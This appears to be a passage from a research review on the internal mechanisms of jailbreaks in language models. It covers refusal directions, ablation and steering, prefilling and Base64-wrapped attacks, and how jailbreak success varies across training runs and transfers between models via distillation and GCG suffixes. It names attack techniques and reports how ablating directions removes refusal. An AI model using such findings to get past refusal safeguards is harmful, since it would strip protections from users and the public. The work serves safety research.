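The last row shows that the reasoning text can preserve much of the steering's effect after the steering stops. The paper also infers that the original reasoning reinforces refusal, because removing it raised compliance from 39% to 70%. Supporting that inference requires another condition, with neither steering nor reasoning, since a model trained to reason before answering might refuse less often just because it had no chance to reason.

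Averaging over a chain of reasoning can also hide changes within it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track refusal through the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the probe's score stayed high for most of the chain, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that, at the first word of the reasoning, words such as "Okay" dominated the last layers whether or not the model eventually refused. The first-word scores used in many patching studies therefore don't suit reasoning models.

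### Long and encoded wrappers

Prefilling, which leaves the prompt unchanged, also allows precise comparisons. Kwon added a harm direction at different points in the reply while Qwen2.5-1.5B was under a prefilling attack. Adding it over the first half of the response window restored refusal in 42% of cases, about the same as adding it throughout. Adding it over the second half restored refusal in 6%, even at double strength. The effect of prefilling is therefore near the start of the reply, but this experiment can't show where a wrapper that rewrites the prompt takes effect.

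The one-word pairs suit only requests whose harm depends on a particular word, and many harmful requests contain no such word. Encoding can also remove any resemblance between the plain and wrapped text. Hu and colleagues caution that a Base64 request the model can't decode may never produce the pattern they describe. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports a related problem with a probe meant to detect the content of encoded requests. A standard statistical test suggested that the probe worked on 14 encodings. After a comparison with text the model couldn't decode, the researchers trusted it on only two and withdrew their result about the model's internals.

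If a wrapper leaves the request readable, researchers could use it to wrap both a harmful and a harmless request that differ by one word. If the two words took the same number of tokens, the wrapped prompts would line up token by token, however long the wrapper was. Patching from the harmful version into the harmless one wouldn't work if the model answered both, but the experiment could use wrapped requests that the model still refuses. If the harmful word took effect at the same layers as in the unwrapped pair, the findings from short prompts would probably extend to that wrapper. Researchers would still have to compare successful jailbreaks with the plain request, where the tokens don't line up.

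## The same prompts given to different models

A study of one model can't show where a mechanism comes from. The jailbreak itself might produce it in any model, the developer's safety training might have created it, or it might have arisen by chance in one training run. *HARC* found that DAN and PAIR left clearly different internal traces on Llama but not on Qwen. Those models differ in architecture, pretraining data and safety training, and any of these could explain the result. A better comparison uses the same prompts on models that differ in only one respect.

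### Before and after safety training

Researchers can give the same prompt to a base model and to the chat model that developers made from it. Subtracting the base model's activation from the chat model's should show what the later training changed. Nakamura points out that this comparison usually changes the prompt as well. Researchers normally put the chat model's prompt inside its chat template but give the base model plain text, because base models come without a template.

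Let a(x) be the chat model's activation on prompt x inside the template, b(x) the base model's activation on the same text, template included, and b₀(x) the base model's activation on the prompt alone. The naive difference is

a(x) − b₀(x) = [a(x) − b(x)] + [b(x) − b₀(x)]

The last bracket is the template's effect on the base model, which is unrelated to training. Giving both models the template removes this term.

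The full protocol also subtracts the average change on harmless prompts, which makes it a difference-in-differences. For a harmful prompt x and harmless prompts y₁ to yₘ, it is

[a(x) − b(x)] − {[a(y₁) − b(y₁)] + … + [a(yₘ) − b(yₘ)]}/m

Nakamura applied all three versions to 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, reading the last token. Template control made the effect of training look much simpler. On Llama-3.1-8B, accounting for 95% of the squared length of the differences took about 46 directions in the naive comparison but only 12 after template control. The number fell from about 34 to 17 on Gemma-2-9B and from about 34 to 16 on Qwen-2.5-7B.

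However, controlling for the template did almost nothing to reveal the refusal direction. For each version, Nakamura took the single direction that accounted for most of the differences and measured its cosine similarity with the chat model's refusal direction, ignoring sign and averaging over layers.

| Model | Naive | Template-controlled | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
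| Gemma-2-9B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The harmless prompts matter because post-training changes how a model handles every chat prompt, and that general change dominates the template-controlled comparison. Part of the change depends on the chat template. *As a Language Model* (2026) compares eight base models with their chat versions on prompts that invite a model to talk about itself. The average self-reference score was 0.72 for base models, 1.27 for chat models without the template and 1.90 for chat models with it. Chat models have learned to respond to the template, so giving a base model the same template can't cancel that response. Subtracting the change on harmless prompts can remove it if the template affects harmful and harmless prompts equally.

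The high cosines in the last column are less impressive than they look. Averaged over the harmful prompts, and rearranged, the full version is

(a_harmful − a_harmless) − (b_harmful − b_harmless)

The first bracket is the refusal direction, computed from the same prompts, so some resemblance between the result and that direction follows from the arithmetic. The cosine mostly reflects how far the base model's contrast moves the result away from the refusal direction.

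A cosine below 1 might even reflect an improvement. A base model also represents differences in topic and phrasing between the two sets of prompts. If post-training doesn't change how the model represents those differences, subtracting the base model's contrast removes them and leaves a cleaner refusal direction than the usual one. Ablating the full version's direction would test this, but Nakamura ablated the template-controlled directions instead.

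Removing the top three directions in the middle layers cut refusal of harmful prompts from 99% to 0% on Gemma, from 96% to 54% on Qwen and from 97% to 80% on Llama. Removing three random directions left refusal at 94% or higher. On Gemma, removing the top direction alone almost eliminated refusal, even though it only weakly resembled the refusal direction. Perhaps removing what makes a model behave like an assistant also removes its refusals. Nakamura counted refusals by searching for keywords, so incoherent answers would also have counted as non-refusals.

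### What the base model already has

Arditi and colleagues found that base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts along the chat model's refusal direction. Later researchers emphasized post-training more. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed a refusal direction for each base model and its chat version and found that the two differed. The chat model's direction worked when they transferred it to the base model, but the base model's direction had limited effect on the chat model. Directions separating true from false statements, however, were very similar before and after post-training.

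*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares a chat model's refusal direction with the corresponding direction at 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining. The cosine similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, about twice the value for a matched control. The paper concludes that post-training builds most of the refusal mechanism.

These results are compatible with the earlier one. Suppose the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is (7, 1) in the base model and the chat model's refusal direction is (0, 1). Their cosine is only 0.14, but the two groups differ by 1 along the refusal direction, which is enough to separate them if prompts within each group vary little in that coordinate. Post-training could then make refusal depend on a distinction that was minor in the base model.

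Ablation is a poor way to look for a refusal mechanism in a base model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) follows the open model OLMo through its training stages and finds a working refusal direction after the first stage of fine-tuning but not before. The base model rarely refused, so ablation had almost no refusals to remove. Adding the direction would have been a fairer test. The paper also notes that the stages differ in both data and training objective, so the change can't be attributed to either one alone.

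*Beyond Shallow Alignment* tries to vary only the training method. It fine-tunes each of three base models in three ways: on example answers (ordinary fine-tuning), on answers preceded by reasoning about safety, and with ORPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In all three models, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-based training. Jailbreak success rates also varied widely. On Gemma-2-9B, the rate was 44% after ordinary fine-tuning, 39% after reasoning-based training and 3% after ORPO.

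The paper attributes these differences to the training method, but the training data also differed. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so its training set had 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000. The reasoning-trained models may also decide whether to refuse while they reason, in which case a direction taken from the prompt would capture less of the decision. With only one model for each combination of method and base model, the comparison can't show how much the results would vary by chance.

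### Models identical except for chance

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026) measures how jailbreak success varies between models trained the same way. It uses 75 base models of a billion parameters each, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets. Models pretrained on the same dataset differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models.

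Researchers sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and used a classifier to measure how often each model failed to refuse. They then correlated these rates between pairs of models. With only 20 samples per prompt, the rates of even identical models would correlate at less than 1, so the researchers divided each correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' rates. For a typical pair from the same pretraining run, this raised the correlation from 0.933 to 0.985.

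| Pretraining run | Pretraining data | Safety data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | 0.984 |
| Different | Same | Same | 0.811 |
| Different | Different | Same | 0.779 |
| Same | Same | Different | 0.558 |
| Different | Same | Different | 0.470 |

The last two rows come from one dataset, and the others average over all 25 datasets. Repeating pretraining had a much larger effect on which prompts jailbroke a model than repeating the safety training did, and changing the pretraining data added little to that effect. Even reusing the seed didn't reproduce a model, because small differences in GPU arithmetic grow during training. Runs that shared a seed correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds on the same dataset.

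The title overstates how much the models differ. The most successful tenth of prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often on another run of the same data. The ranking of attacks was less stable. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the best one on a given model was also the best in 67% of comparisons with a model from the same run, but in only 27% with a model from another run. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points, the order reversed 2% of the time within a run and 25% between runs.

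Chance matters most for particular combinations of template and request. The researchers estimated how strong each template was and how easily each request succeeded, then subtracted both effects. The remainder correlated at 0.946 between models from the same training run, but at only 0.421 between models from different runs on the same data. An explanation of why a template works with one request and not another may therefore be largely about the training run that produced the model.

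Changing the safety data had a larger effect than changing the run, but only on some prompts. For models from the same run, the correlation fell to 0.390 on prompts from WildJailbreak, whose training examples were in the original safety data but not in the replacement. It was 0.821 on human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench. Safety training evidently has the most influence on jailbreaks that resemble its examples.

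The classifier missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which fell to 28% after a check against human labels. In the human labels for four of the models, correlations were still higher within a run than between runs.

### Refusal directions in separate runs

The refusal directions of models from different training runs were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.02, against 0.95 for models from the same run. The runs may still refuse in the same way, because training arranges each run's activations arbitrarily, and directions with the same function can therefore point anywhere relative to one another.

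To allow for this, the researchers fitted a rotation that matched one model's activations to another's on the same tokens, then used it to carry the first model's refusal direction over to the second. On average, ablating the rotated direction increased compliance with plain harmful requests by 90% as much as ablating the second model's own direction. Without rotation, the direction had almost no effect, and with a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts, the figure was 4%. The rotated direction wasn't necessarily the same as the model's own, though. Some rotated directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to one of the model's own candidate directions worked better than others with a similarity above 0.9.

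The researchers then asked whether refusal directions explained why the runs fell to different jailbreaks. When two runs differed on a prompt, the one with the higher reading along its refusal direction tended to refuse more often. The researchers had decided beforehand that a correlation below 0.3 would mean something else explained the difference, one from 0.3 up to 0.5 would mean the refusal direction partly explained it, and one of 0.5 or above would mean the refusal direction explained it.

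At the layer and token the researchers originally chose, the correlation was 0.31. An exploratory search on 12 models suggested that layer 13 and the last token would work better. The researchers recorded that choice before looking at new models, where the correlation was 0.58 across 72 pairs. If they had searched and tested on the same models, they might have picked a layer and token where the correlation was high only by chance.

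They also intervened. For each prompt, they changed one model's reading along its own refusal direction to match the reading in a model from another run, after putting both on a common scale. The share of the difference that this removed is

[r(edited, other) − r(original, other)] / [r(original, twin) − r(original, other)]

where r is the correlation in non-refusal rates and the twin comes from the same run as the original. Across 12 pairings, the share was 0.49. Giving the readings to the wrong prompts made the models less alike. About half of the difference between runs therefore passes through this one number per prompt. The experiment doesn't show why a prompt gets a higher reading in one run than in another.

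The researchers predicted in advance that models from the same pretraining run would correlate above 0.811 even after a change of safety data. The correlation was 0.558, so by their own rule they had to limit their conclusion about pretraining runs to models with the same safety training.

Harm directions were much less reliable, probably because the harmful and harmless prompts differed in their final punctuation. In 71 of the 75 runs, the request's final token explained at least 97% of the variation in readings along the harm direction. In the other four, it explained at most 5%, and the researchers couldn't tell what the direction measured instead. Testing only one model could not have revealed this split.

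### Jailbreaks that transfer

Many jailbreaks made for one model also work on others, which suggests that they exploit something the models share. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent prompts similarly. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

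They couldn't compare activations directly, because models differ in the size and arrangement of their vectors. Instead, they took 10,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model, using activations four-fifths of the way through the layers. Similarity is the number of neighbour links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one has. If the models agree on an average of s neighbours per prompt, that is

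s/(200 − s)

A similarity of 0.5 means that they agree on about 67 of the 100 neighbours. Unrelated arrangements would agree on about one.

Angell and colleagues measured transfer by calculating how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted its success on the other. Transfer was never poor between very similar models, but it varied between less similar ones. Similar models often come from the same developer and may have had similar safety training, so the correlation doesn't show that similar representations cause transfer.

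Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless Alpaca prompts. The training data also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its safeguards. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours to 59. After distillation, jailbreaks that worked well on the students transferred better to the teachers, as did GCG suffixes optimised on the students.

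The teachers' answers contained nothing harmful, so the students can't have copied their refusals of harmful requests. The experiment is good evidence that transfer depends on more than shared safety data, but it doesn't isolate similarity as the cause. Similarity was measured on prompts also used for training, which could exaggerate its increase. The extra training on refusals may also have made the students harder to jailbreak. The jailbreaks that still worked would then be stronger and likely to transfer better to any model. Testing these jailbreaks on an unrelated third model would show whether the improvement was specific to the teacher.

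### What one checkpoint can support

An intervention on one checkpoint (one saved set of trained weights) can show how a jailbreak works there, but not that the technique generally works the same way. It can also refute a universal claim. For example, a single jailbreak that leaves the harm signal intact disproves the claim that all jailbreaks work by hiding harm. Claims that one technique is stronger than another are especially fragile because the best template often changed between runs.

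Repeating an experiment on Llama, Gemma and Qwen is most useful when the results agree, because the models differ in many ways and a mechanism found in all of them probably doesn't depend on any one of those differences. Disagreement is harder to interpret. For example, MPT's results differed from those of the other models that Ball and colleagues steered, and either its safety training or chance could have been the cause.

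To separate these causes, researchers need to apply the same safety training to models from several pretraining runs, and several kinds of safety training to models from the same run. Adding pretraining runs makes estimates more precise than repeating the safety training does. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the estimated standard error of a dataset's average non-refusal rate was 3.4 percentage points with one model, 2.9 with four models from the same pretraining run, and 2.4 with one model from each of two runs.

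Such collections of runs are rare for larger models because pretraining is expensive. The gap between same-run and different-run correlations was 0.20 at 150 million parameters, 0.21 at 300 million and 0.17 at one billion. Most activation studies of jailbreaks use models of about seven or eight billion parameters, and nobody has yet made the same comparison at that size.
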